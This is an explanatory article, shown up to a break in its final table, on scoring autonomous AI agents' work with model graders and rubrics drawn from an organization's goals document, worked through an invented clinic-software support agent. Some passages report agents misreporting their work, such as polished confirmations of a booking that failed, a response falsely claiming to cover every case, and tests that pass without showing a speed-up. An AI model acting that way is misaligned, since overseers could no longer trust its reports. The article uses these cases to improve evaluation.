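# Scoring autonomous AI agents' work against an organization's written goals with model graders

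## What a goals document, a rubric and a model grader are

Model grading means using one AI model to score another AI system's work. Researchers often call it "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a customer database. An agent can work for hours before anyone sees the result. To score that work against its goals, a company needs a written statement of those goals and a written list of requirements, drawn from the statement, that a model can check.

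The statement is the goals document. It sets out what an organization wants, in what order of priority and within what limits. Take an invented company that sells booking software to clinics and has an agent handling its support cases. (The company, its cases and all its figures are made up.) Version 1 of its goals document has four lines:

1. Cut the median wait for a fix from five days to two.
2. Never expose patient data.
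3. Write so that a receptionist can act without help.
4. Put existing customers before new ones.

Line 1 is a target across all cases, so no single reply can meet it. Line 2 is a limit that applies in every case. Line 3 describes how the agent should write, and line 4 determines who waits when the agent cannot get to everybody at once.

Suppose a clinic complains that its appointment reminders have gone out an hour late since the clocks changed. The agent opens the clinic's account, finds a wrong time-zone setting, corrects it and writes back to the receptionist. The deliverable, or finished product, is the corrected setting and the reply. The trajectory is the record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls and their results. A grader may need both, because an accurate and friendly reply does not show whether the agent left the patient records alone while it looked for the fault.

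A criterion is one requirement that a piece of work either meets or does not, for example that the reply contains no patient's name. A rubric is the full list of criteria, with their weights, for scoring one kind of work. The company might make the criterion about names a gate, so that a reply that fails it is rejected regardless of its other scores. The grader is the model that does the scoring. Papers also call it a judge or an autograder. Some papers call a single criterion a rubric, and *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, uses "rubric" for both a single criterion and the full list.

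In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement. They say a rubric for model output should state its criteria in words, organize them, keep them independent of one another, and make each one checkable by different evaluators with the same result. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a sample rubric in *Define outcomes*, the manual for a grading feature it sells. The sample is for a spreadsheet that values a company from its expected cash flows. One criterion requires all the figures to be in a single .xlsx file, which a short program could confirm. Another requires the growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable", and a short program could not determine whether they are reasonable.

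### Why organizations use a model

A program should probably do the checking wherever it can. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, recommends this because code is fast, cheap and reproducible. A few lines of code could confirm that the clinic's time zone is now right. But code can be too rigid. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, the grading program penalized the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after engineers fixed this and several other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, so rigid grading doesn't account for the whole increase.

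Much office work has no single expected answer. A receptionist could act on many different replies about late reminders. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) says companies turned to model graders partly because code cannot assess the nuance of reasoning in ordinary language. In practice, companies use both code and model graders. Anthropic sketches a refund case in which a program checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, while a model checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

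People can also do this grading, but slowly. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, has rubrics with hundreds of entries, and expert grading took tens of hours in early trials. Even for the simpler job of comparing deliverables, experts needed over an hour per task on average in *GDPval* (2025), a collection of professional tasks from many occupations. A model trained to make the same comparisons was faster and cheaper, and agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so no grader could have matched all of them.

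Model graders cost more than code-based graders and can give different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next. Anthropic says they need to be calibrated against human graders before anyone relies on them.

### Three ways of grading

The grader can judge the criteria one at a time. Chen and colleagues call this kind of rubric atomic, because the evaluator decides "whether" the work meets a criterion and never "how much". In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, the grader inspects the result and judges one criterion per turn. Some criteria concern correctness and others safety, and a task passes only if the result meets all of them. If the grader finds a criterion ambiguous, the run does not pass.

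*MyPCBench* turns the verdicts into a number instead. Its grader reads the complete trajectory afresh for each criterion, with every screenshot, and returns success or failure. The score for a task is

$$s = \sum_r w_r s_r$$

where $s_r$ is 1 if the work meets criterion $r$ and 0 if it does not, and the weights $w_r$ add up to 1. Say the clinic company has three criteria with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reply fails only the last. The reply scores 0.8 by this formula. Under the *ShellBench* rule it fails.

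Alternatively, the grader can return a single score for the whole reply, such as 4 out of 5. What Chen and colleagues call analytic rubrics fall between this and the atomic form, with a separate graded score for each dimension of quality. The grader can also compare two outputs and choose the better one, as the experts did in *GDPval*.

Overall scores tend to bunch together, which is a known weakness. *PersEvalBench* (2026) ran five graders on 403 pairs of replies, in which one reply used the customer's history appropriately and the other did not. When the graders scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, they tied the two in 35.9% of pairs and scored the good one higher in 63.0%. When they saw both replies together and chose between them, they were right 89.0% of the time. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models come up with hypotheses, found the same bunching. In its scientific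 domains, 95% to 98% of assessments were 4.0 or higher on a five-point scale. Direct choice spread the models out much further and ranked some of them differently.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, explains part of this with a piece of measurement theory. Suppose a company compares several AI systems using one grader and an overall score. Some of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between the systems; call it $\sigma_s^2$. Some of it arises because this particular grader happens to favor particular systems; call that $\sigma_{sj}^2$. Adding more test items averages away most other noise but leaves the grader's leanings where they were. Reliability, the share of variation in the averaged scores that reflects the systems themselves, therefore cannot rise above

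$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

however many items the company adds. On MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot questions, Anand put this ceiling at 0.600 across nine graders and at 0.798 across the six current ones, where the usual standard is 0.8. Three other sets of questions cleared the standard with the current graders, so the problem is not universal. When the graders chose between two outputs instead, the ceiling rose to 0.986. The price was a bias toward whichever output came first: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging deals with much of that, at twice the cost.

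These problems with overall scores don't make direct choice the right tool for a goals document. Direct choice needs a second output for comparison, picks a winner even when both replies expose a patient's name, and gives no reason for the choice. In *PersEvalBench*, neither the overall score nor the choice could show whether a bad reply had used the customer's history too little or too much. A verdict on each criterion shows the company which requirement a reply failed. The totals of these verdicts can also bunch together, since five equally weighted criteria allow only six possible totals, but the three studies tested graded scales, so they don't show how much this matters. *Before the Action* sensibly uses direct choice for ranking and keeps the rubric scores for diagnosis.

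### Who grades this way now

Every, a media company, offers a writing agent called Spiral. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a grader scores each of Spiral's drafts against a rubric of Every's editorial principles and the user's own voice, and the customer sees only the drafts that pass. Anthropic's feature can also send failed work back to the agent for another attempt. Writing down editorial principles takes work of its own. In an essay about building an earlier AI editor, a writer at Every (2025) described giving a chatbot the company's best-regarded pieces and asking it to identify patterns. It listed several, such as establishing the stakes within 150 words. The writer added three principles by hand, including "optimistic realism", believing that no model would find them from the examples.

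Wisedocs, which processes documents for medical claims, uses an agent to audit the data that its other models have extracted. A grader checks each audit against a rubric built mainly from the company's standard operating procedures. *Agentic Document Verification with Claude Managed Agents* reports that human auditors working with the agent finished 50% faster and caught 30% more mistakes than auditors alone. Auditors alone were still faster and caught more mistakes than the agent alone, and experts verify the agent's reports before the process closes. Wisedocs gives no figures for how often the grader's verdicts were right.

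Microsoft sells tools for building such a grader. Its *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* (2026) uses the example of an agent that answers staff questions about human resources. The organization using the agent writes instructions in plain language (no speculation about promotions, no prying into private matters) and a set of labels, each of which counts as a pass or a fail. A reply that breaks several rules gets only the label for the most serious one, so a privacy violation can hide a second fault. Microsoft reports accuracy above 98% over 540 conversations and ten custom graders, "when instructions and labels were clear, scoped, and mutually exclusive". That condition is a significant qualification, because writing clear and exclusive labels is the hard part of building a grader.

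Paperclip is open-source software for running a company staffed by AI agents, including an agent as chief executive. It has the nearest thing to a goals document built into a product. Paperclip arranges goals on four levels (company, team, agent and task), and every task must trace to a goal. In its example, building a login system supports the launch of a first product, which supports reaching $1 million in monthly recurring revenue.

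Paperclip links work to these goals but does not score work against them. According to Paperclip's *Goals*, the software computes no percentage. A person or the chief-executive agent sets each goal's status by hand, and a parent goal's status does not follow from those beneath it. Paperclip's *Work agents own end to end* describes agents handing their work to a reviewer along with acceptance criteria, and other agents writing periodic reports on progress toward the goals. An optional template, Paperclip's *QA Acceptance*, has users write pass-or-fail criteria for each new feature and requires evidence such as a screenshot. Paperclip's *Task Watchdogs* describes a supervising agent that looks at stopped work and either accepts the stop or gets the work moving again. These checks produce verdicts on tasks or written reviews. The criteria in the QA template come from the feature at hand, and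 the template has no step for deriving them from the company's goals.

### What one score can blur

Suppose the clinic company's agent averages 0.9 on its rubric. If the grader marked correctly, the work mostly met the criteria. But the criteria may not express the company's goals, and even if they do, the company may be no better off.

Criteria can look reasonable and still fail to measure the goal. In *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), OpenAI warns that a rubric can give superficial items too much weight over the overall aim. For example, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined code changes that agents had written to make programs run faster. When an accepted change came with tests, in most cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such a change would meet a criterion such as "the change includes a passing test", but the tests would not show whether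 the code was faster.

Work can also fail the criteria but still serve somebody well. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but the engineers thought its solution was better for the passenger, though an airline might well disagree. Who is right depends on whose goals the rubric was meant to express, which can't be determined from the score.

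*What Does Done Even Mean?* (Dotta, 2026), by Paperclip's creator, separates the different claims people make when they call work "done". The lowest level is the author's own claim to have finished, followed by independent review, verification against a standard, approval, and accountability to the real-world outcome. A grader with a rubric can verify work against a standard, but it cannot show whether the work brought any benefit in the real world. This is why both OpenAI and Anthropic advise companies to keep running A/B tests, in which some customers get the new version and others the old.

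Every reply could pass every criterion without the company meeting line 1 of its goals document, because the median wait could stay at five days if cases sit in a queue before the agent starts on them. To check whether the wait has fallen, the clinic company needs the opening and closing times of cases from its help-desk records. Ideally, it would compare them with the times for a group of clinics whose cases still go to human staff.

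## Turning a goals document into criteria that can be checked

The clinic company can get its median wait from help-desk records, but those records don't show how well the agent handled any one case. To judge that, the company needs criteria, and none of the four lines in its goals document can be used as a criterion unchanged. Somebody has to decide what each line requires in a single case and where a grader could look to check whether the agent did it.

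OpenAI advises companies to give this job to a small team that includes experts in the work, because engineers alone should not judge what best serves customers. The team writes down the system's purpose, traces the work from start to finish, and defines what success looks like at each step and what to avoid. It also reviews 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system and sorts the errors into types. At the clinic company, this review might reveal that receptionists get stuck on terms like "UTC offset", a problem nobody would have thought to mention in a goals document.

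### From a sentence to a criterion

The team can start by numbering the separate demands in the document. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes a way of turning written policies into rules that a computer can enforce, also begins with a numbered set of single requirements. Line 2 of the clinic company's document, "Never expose patient data", contains at least two demands: the reply must not include a patient's details, and the agent must not open patient records that it doesn't need. A grader can check the first by reading the reply but needs the trajectory to check the second.

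Each demand then needs evidence. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long professional projects, lists the files to examine and the evidence to judge by for every criterion. In one case, a client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million, and the agent put the right amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations. This work would meet a criterion such as "the workbook records the corrected payment", so the criterion needs to name the schedule. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises people evaluating coding agents to check that the agent used something correctly, because the output can mention it even if the code doesn't work. For the clinic with late reminders, the best evidence is a test reminder that goes out at the right hour. A corrected time-zone setting is weaker evidence, since the fault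 may have had a second cause.

A goal that combines several demands has to be split into separate criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write two to ten yes-or-no items per task, each with exactly one requirement. Anthropic's sample rubric has a criterion that combines two requirements, a single .xlsx file and "clearly labeled sheets". If the agent delivers one file with sheets named Sheet1 and Sheet2, it meets only the first requirement, so neither a pass nor a fail is right for the whole criterion.

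The criteria also need to specify dates and sources. "Within two days" could mean two working days or 48 hours, and the clock could start when the clinic reports the fault or when the agent opens the case. The starting point matters a good deal because cases can sit in a queue. Facts also change during the work. Liu and colleagues graded each intermediate submission against the information available to the agent at that point, which seems the fair rule for a support reply as well.

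Some criteria don't apply to every case. If the agent hands a case to a human colleague because it lacks permission to fix the fault, there is no fix to test, and a pass or fail on "the fix works" would be misleading. Microsoft recommends a third verdict, "skipped", with a written condition for using it. The company should write that condition in advance so that the grader doesn't have to supply one.

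Finally, the team records which sentence of the goals document each criterion comes from. *From Code to Requirements* (2026), a paper about recovering business rules from existing software, ties every criterion to a business rule, a step in the user's journey and a test. When these conflict, test evidence outranks the business rules, and the rules outrank aspirational descriptions of the journey. That order suits a description of what software already does, but a goals document describes what a company wants to change, so it should probably outrank current practice.

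The record also allows a check in the other direction, from criterion back to goal. In *Formal Policy Enforcement*, a model sees a finished rule without the policy text, describes what the rule requires, and compares its description with the original. For example, the clinic company has a criterion that the agent close each case or escalate it (hand it to a person) within two days. Somebody who had never seen the goals document would read this as a limit on how long the agent may hold a case, but line 1 is about the median wait for a fix. If, out of 100 cases, the agent fixes 45 within two days, promptly escalates 40 to staff who take a week over them, and is late with the other 15, it meets the criterion in 85 cases. But fewer than half the clinics have a working fix within two days, so the median wait is still above two days.

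The company's first rubric might look like this:

| Line | Criterion | Evidence | Does not apply when | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fix works | A test reminder or similar trial | The agent escalates the case | 5 |
| 3 | The reply lists the receptionist's steps | The reply | The receptionist has nothing to do | 3 |
| 3 | The reply has no unexplained technical terms | The reply | (always applies) | 2 |
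| 1 | The agent closes or escalates the case within two days of the clinic's report | Help-desk times | (always applies) | 4 |
| 2 | The agent exposes no patient data | The reply and the trajectory | (always applies) | Gate |

The agent's own instructions need much the same discipline. The Goals feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps the agent working until a stated result is true. According to OpenAI's guide, a strong Goal states the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how to choose the next attempt, and when to stop and report a blockage. The guide gives "Improve performance" as an example of a weak Goal, and its stronger version is to bring p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. A Goal can also be too narrow.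 "Fix the failing checkout test" may send the agent to the wrong place if the fault is in other software that the checkout relies on.

Most of this carries over to a rubric. The outcome becomes the weighted criteria, and the limits on what may get worse or what the agent may touch work naturally as gates. The rubric also needs the rule for stopping, which is easy to forget, because without it a grader can't distinguish a sensible escalation from giving up.

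### Goals that resist conversion

Line 4, "Put existing customers before new ones", has no row in the table because a single reply doesn't show the order in which the agent takes up cases. The company could instead use the queue log to count each week how often the agent took up a new customer's case while an existing customer was waiting. The line also doesn't settle whether a new clinic that has lost all its bookings should wait behind an old one that wants a different logo. Managers have to decide that, because if the person writing the criteria guesses, the guess becomes policy without anyone having agreed to it.

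Other results take months to appear. The company presumably wants faster fixes partly so that clinics renew their contracts, but a support case from March doesn't show whether the clinic later renewed. The company can score an earlier result that it believes leads to renewals, such as a working fix within two days, and test that belief once it has the renewal data. Until then, it should mark the criterion as a stand-in. OpenAI acknowledges in its advice to businesses that some qualities are difficult or impossible to measure, and that traditional business metrics will sometimes be important.

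Goals documents also state values without a way to test them. One of OpenAI's examples of a well-stated purpose is "Convert qualified inbound emails into scheduled demos while staying on brand." A grader can count the demos but could interpret "on brand" in almost any way. Line 3 of the clinic company's document is easier to check because it suggests giving the reply to a receptionist and seeing whether she can act on it. The company can't do that for every case, so two criteria about the reply take the place of that test. An occasional trial with a real receptionist would show whether they are good substitutes.

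When a value doesn't suggest a test, criteria are usually drawn from examples. Anthropic recommends showing Claude a piece of work known to be good, asking what makes it good, and turning the analysis into a rubric. It says this often works better than writing criteria without an example. One good example has many features, though, and most are incidental. A good reply to a clinic may be 120 words long and open with an apology, for instance. Adding a few bad examples helps, because features that the good and bad replies share can't explain the difference in quality.

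Some demands will remain unclear after all this. RuVerBench, a test of graders, discarded about 6% of its source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. The clinic company can leave such a demand out of the rubric, where it would mostly add noise, but keep it in the goals document and have people judge it on a sample of cases.

### Weights, penalties and gates

The company now needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, wrote 2,593 criteria for agents that search the web and produce long reports, and scored each report with

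$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is again the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ the verdict on it, 1 or 0. Some criteria describe faults, such as a factual error, and have negative weights, so work that "meets" them loses points. The score is therefore the weights of the criteria met, minus any penalties, divided by the sum of the positive weights. (Sharma and colleagues also tried a verdict of "partially satisfied", worth half.) A criterion that doesn't apply to a case should drop out of both sums.

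In the clinic company's rubric, the positive weights add up to 14. A reply that misses only the third criterion, because it mentions a "UTC offset" without explanation, scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14 = 12/14, or 86%. If the same reply also quotes a patient's name and appointment, and the company deducts 3 points for exposing patient data, the score falls to 9/14, or 64%. With a pass mark of 60%, the reply still passes, even though line 2 begins with "Never".

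The limit has to be a gate, because a penalty that is big enough now may be too small once criteria are added. To fail a reply that is otherwise perfect, the penalty has to exceed $(1 - t)W$, where $t$ is the pass mark and $W$ is the sum of the positive weights. Here that is 0.4 × 14 = 5.6, so a penalty of 6 would be enough. But if the company later adds criteria that bring $W$ to 20, an otherwise perfect reply with a leak scores 14/20, or 70%, and passes again.

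*ResearchRubrics* has no gates. It labels criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory, but the formula only counts them more heavily than the rest. Sharma and colleagues, who created it, point out that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in core requirements or only a lack of polish. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same formula but set the score to zero if a project triggers a fatal gate. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognize the real problem in a piece of professional work, is stricter and gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails. If they all pass, the work starts at 0.40 and earns the rest from optional criteria.

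*KWBench* also sensibly requires each mandatory criterion to correspond to a specific failure with a real consequence. One such criterion requires that an employee's goals not depend on teammates, because an employee preparing a legal case would blame those teammates for any missed goal. The clinic company could easily name the harm from a leaked appointment but would struggle to name a comparable harm from the words "UTC offset", so the criterion about those words should still affect only the number of points.

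*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, describes a drawback of gates: a reply with one miss can score the same as a reply with twenty. If a reply leaks a name, it scores zero whether or not the agent fixed the fault, so engineers lose information they need to improve the agent. Keeping the ungated score as well, as Liu and colleagues do for diagnosis, preserves that information. The company should also count gate failures separately, since averaging can hide them. If 99 replies score 86% and one scores zero for exposing patient data, the average is still about 85%.

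Between a weight and a gate there is room for a cap. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a set of programming tasks written by experienced engineers, call a criterion of this kind a blocker. With $\kappa$ as the cap, the final score is

$$S' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min(S, \kappa) & \text{if no gate fails but a blocker does} \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

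The clinic company needs a cap on the score of any reply that fails "the fix works". Without one, a reply that fails only that criterion scores 9/14, or 64%, and passes even though the reminders still go out late. A cap of 50% prevents it from passing but still lets a clear and prompt reply score higher than a very poor one. Vrdoljak and colleagues used partial credit to preserve such differences. Four of the models they tested earned full credit in only 1% to 4% of runs, so pass-or-fail scoring would have shown little difference between them. With partial credit, one scored 40% and the others scored between 32% and 34%.

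If a clinic reports two faults at once, the company may want a failed criterion to affect only part of the score. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, arranges its criteria in a tree. If an agent fails an essential criterion, it fails that branch but can still earn partial credit from other branches.

Weights also set priorities less strictly than they appear to. "The fix works" has the highest weight in the clinic company's rubric, 5, but the other three criteria add up to 9. To make the order of priority strict, each weight would have to exceed the sum of those below it, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. The lowest criterion would then hardly affect the score, so few companies will want this throughout. Splitting a demand into several criteria also changes its influence on the score unless they share the original weight. Line 3 has two criteria in the table, worth 5 points together,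 the same as "The fix works", and somebody should decide whether clear writing matters as much as a working fix.

The grader should only judge the criteria, and a program should apply the weights and gates, as in *DeliverBench*. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes noted that a response failed an essential criterion but still preferred it because its explanation was better, treating a requirement as a quality to trade off.

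### How wording affects the verdicts

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how a rubric's wording affects agreement between model and human scores. The researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 score student essays and judge whether chatbot answers followed instructions. They compared the results with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Then they edited the rubrics, adding any context they had and three examples (one strong, one middling and one weak), and gave the models one criterion at a time.

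On the essays, GPT-4o always agreed with people more after these edits than when it was asked about all the criteria at once, and the gain was usually statistically significant. For word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Llama benefited less, and when it was already judging one criterion at a time, adding the examples and context lowered its tau for word choice on that same set from 0.547 to 0.507.

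On the instruction-following task, nearly all the gain came from separating the criteria. GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.167 to 0.464 when it answered each yes-or-no question separately, and adding examples raised it only to 0.471. When GPT-4o answered all the questions at once, it was heavily biased toward "yes". The examples may have helped so little because they came with different questions from the ones being judged. The clinic company should therefore give each criterion an example, taken from its own support replies, of that criterion being met or unmet.

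Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complexity tends to lower agreement, though not consistently. Splitting the overall rubric into separate qualities generally helped for the essays with the most complicated rubric. For two sets with simpler rubrics, a single overall score mostly agreed with people better than separate scores did. Splitting is more worthwhile when it removes a hard decision than when the original question was already easy. Both models date from 2024, so these effects may differ in size for current graders.

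Sharma and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement with people using macro F1, which averages accuracy over the possible verdicts so that a common verdict can't dominate, and is 1 for a perfect match. Adding a few short examples in brackets to each criterion raised agreement slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 on yes-or-no verdicts. But when a model rewrote the criteria with added qualifiers and examples, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Sharma and colleagues think the longer versions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the originals. They also found much lower agreement with three possible verdicts (0.53 to 0.57) than with two. Some of that gap is expected, because three options leave more room to disagree.

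The effect of having a model rewrite a rubric seems to depend on what the model is allowed to add. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite rubrics, told it not to add anything new to measure, and found no detectable change in agreement with people on any of three datasets. So rewriting by a model need not do the damage Sharma and colleagues saw, but it didn't help here either.

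In Han and Kim's main experiment, five graders scored the same work, and the model rewrote only the criteria on which they disagreed most. On a dataset of news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other then rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not improve. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. A company that measured only agreement among its graders would have thought the summary rubric had improved.

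Disagreement between graders is still useful for finding unclear criteria. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three financial analysts judged 4,052 items from financial reports. The analysts disagreed on 60% of the items where the models disagreed, but on only about 17% of those where the models were unanimous. The clinic company could have three models apply a draft rubric, then ask its support staff what the company meant by the criteria on which the models disagreed.

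### Criteria written by people and by models

Writing criteria by hand is slow. *ResearchRubrics* required over 2,800 hours of this work for 101 tasks. A model could instead read the goals document and draft the criteria.

The most discouraging evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had seven models choose the better of two responses in 1,147 pairs, using criteria written either by the model itself or by people. The models chose correctly 47% to 60% of the time with their own criteria and 73% to 85% with the human criteria, and each model gained 22 to 28 percentage points. Lists generated by five methods contained at most 54% of the criteria that people considered necessary, and more than half of their items matched nothing on the human lists.

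One task was to write code to convert a database query "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric gave credit for admitting this, while the generated one required particular software libraries and so favored a response that falsely claimed to handle every case. The accuracy gap between human and generated criteria was widest on safety. The rubric-based methods were right 25% to 39% of the time with generated criteria, which is worse than guessing, and 89% to 95% of the time with human criteria, which specified when to refuse.

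Zhang and colleagues picked pairs that were hard to judge, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Still, the same kind of mistake could affect how a support agent is graded. If someone writes in asking when a certain patient is due at the clinic, the agent should refuse to say, but a rubric drafted from general ideas about helpful support would mark that refusal down.

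A study in medicine is more encouraging. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for notes that an AI system drafts from medical appointments. Each of the 823 cases had two rubrics written by clinicians and one written by OpenAI's o3 model, and the researchers compared how the rubrics ranked ten versions of the note. For the first four versions of the system, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's. In later experiments, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.42 to 0.46 between the model's rubrics and the clinicians', and 0.38 to 0.43 among the clinicians' own. The model's rubrics cost about a thousandth as much.

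Part of this change is an artifact. The system had improved so much that the median score was about 95%, and when nearly every note scores close to the top, the ranking depends on small chance differences and any two rubrics will disagree. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, though they credit some of the change to better rubrics from the model. Agreement between clinicians was also low. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics put about 70% of pairs in the same order. A rubric written by one expert partly reflects that expert's taste, so it is worth having a second person review it.

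Models also draft better rubrics when they have more information about local standards. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores from generated rubrics correlated only moderately with scores from human-written ones (0.33 to 0.55), and the best results came when the model was first given rubrics for similar questions. A company that has already written one good rubric can therefore expect better drafts of the next.

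Many projects have both models and people write the criteria. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks, has a model draft the criteria, an expert rewrite and weight them, and at least one other expert review the result. Sharma and colleagues avoided this because they suspected that people who start from a model's draft stay too close to it, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. For the clinic company, it is reasonable for people to write the gates and anything that involves refusing or escalating before they look at a model's draft. A model can then suggest the more routine criteria. A few days of staff time is worth spending on this because the company uses the same rubric for thousands of replies.

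### Trying out the rubric

A company needs to test a rubric on work whose quality it already knows, no matter who wrote the rubric. Shah and colleagues had each clinician pick the best and worst of several notes before writing any criteria. They accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score over three grading runs was above the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Practicing clinicians wrote them, so expertise doesn't guarantee criteria that a model can apply as intended.

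Vrdoljak and colleagues use a different test for their programming tasks. The engineer's own solution must score 1. Unchanged code, and code changed only by adding a comment, must score 0 and fail every criterion. Many tasks also include a different valid solution that must pass or a deliberate cheat that must fail.

The clinic company's rubric would pass an agent that escalates a case at once and sends the receptionist nothing. An empty reply has no unexplained technical terms, which earns 2 points, and the prompt escalation earns 4. "The fix works" doesn't apply to an escalated case, so the total available is 9, and the agent passes with 6/9, or 67%. If the grader also decides that the receptionist has nothing to do, the other criterion about the reply doesn't apply either, and the score is 6/6. The company can correct this by adding a sentence saying that both criteria about the reply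 count as unmet if there is no reply. The same case then scores 4/9, or 44%, and fails.

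## Setting up the grader: what it sees, what it returns and how the agent revises

Once its rubric fails the empty reply, the clinic company can set up a grader to apply the rubric. The grader's prompt contains the criteria, some record of the agent's work and instructions on how to answer. The company has to decide what goes into each, and whether to send failed work back to the agent.

### The deliverable or the whole trajectory

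A grader that sees only the request and the final reply can't detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, though it may still flag many of the faulty runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed this on a simulated support desk, where a program planted one fault at a time in correct runs. For four types of fault that didn't change the reply, a small grader flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because it saw the same text in both. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of correct runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged, which gives zero here. The difference rose to 0.69 when the same grader saw every step but was asked only about the reply, and to 1.00 when the prompt told it to check each step.

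The clinic company's grader therefore needs to see more than the agent's reply to apply the gate. But trajectories are long, and they include the agent's own account of its work, which graders tend to give credit for. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that check the customer's identity, explain a plan and end with a polished confirmation of a booking that failed.

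*APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of agents on 480 tasks, gives the grader the agent's output and a log of the changes its actions caused, but not the trajectory. On 747 criteria that experts had also labeled, the grader was right 98.5% of the time, with a false acceptance rate of 1.3% and a false rejection rate of 1.9%.

The clinic company could use a log of changes to confirm that the agent had corrected the time zone, but that log would not include patient records the agent had only read. For the gate, the grader should get the database's access log, which the agent doesn't write and so can't embellish. The grader needs only the reply to score the two criteria about wording.

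### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more, but it matters a good deal when the record is long. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the paper that introduced RuVerBench, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge either one criterion or several per call. The models judged research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and coding agents' trajectories averaging about 49,000.

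On the reports, adding criteria changed graders' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on met and on unmet cases) by anywhere from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5. On the trajectories, every model did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. Individual figures are noisy because the test used only about 170 coding items, of which probably about 30 were unmet. One model, for example, gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four. The overall direction is still clear. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the grader having to make several decisions over the same long record, with the evidence for each scattered across tool calls, edits and repairs.

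Whether to grade criteria together or in separate calls seems to matter less for short texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared graders with a cheaper kind of model on essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. They reached the same conclusions whether the graders read the whole rubric or one criterion at a time. They also note that separate calls raise the cost by much less than the number of criteria would suggest. The clinic company could reasonably put its two criteria about the reply in one call and the gate in another.

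### Simple and elaborate graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, April 2026), published by the nonprofit research organization RAND, compares five grading methods and favors the simpler ones. It tests them on four sets of work that experts had already scored: student essays, chatbot responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and logs of agents ordering DNA. The simplest method puts the whole rubric in one call and asks for one score. A second judges a list of items one at a time, and a third has a model break the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria with fitted weights. A fourth has a model rewrite the rubric, and a fifth has software tune the prompt on synthetic examples.

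The table shows the errors for GPT-4.1, one of the five models in the study. Each figure is the average distance from the experts' score, adjusted for the length of the scale, so lower is better. "Split" means the tree for the first two sets and the list of items for the other two.

| Work | Whole rubric, one call | Split | Rewritten rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
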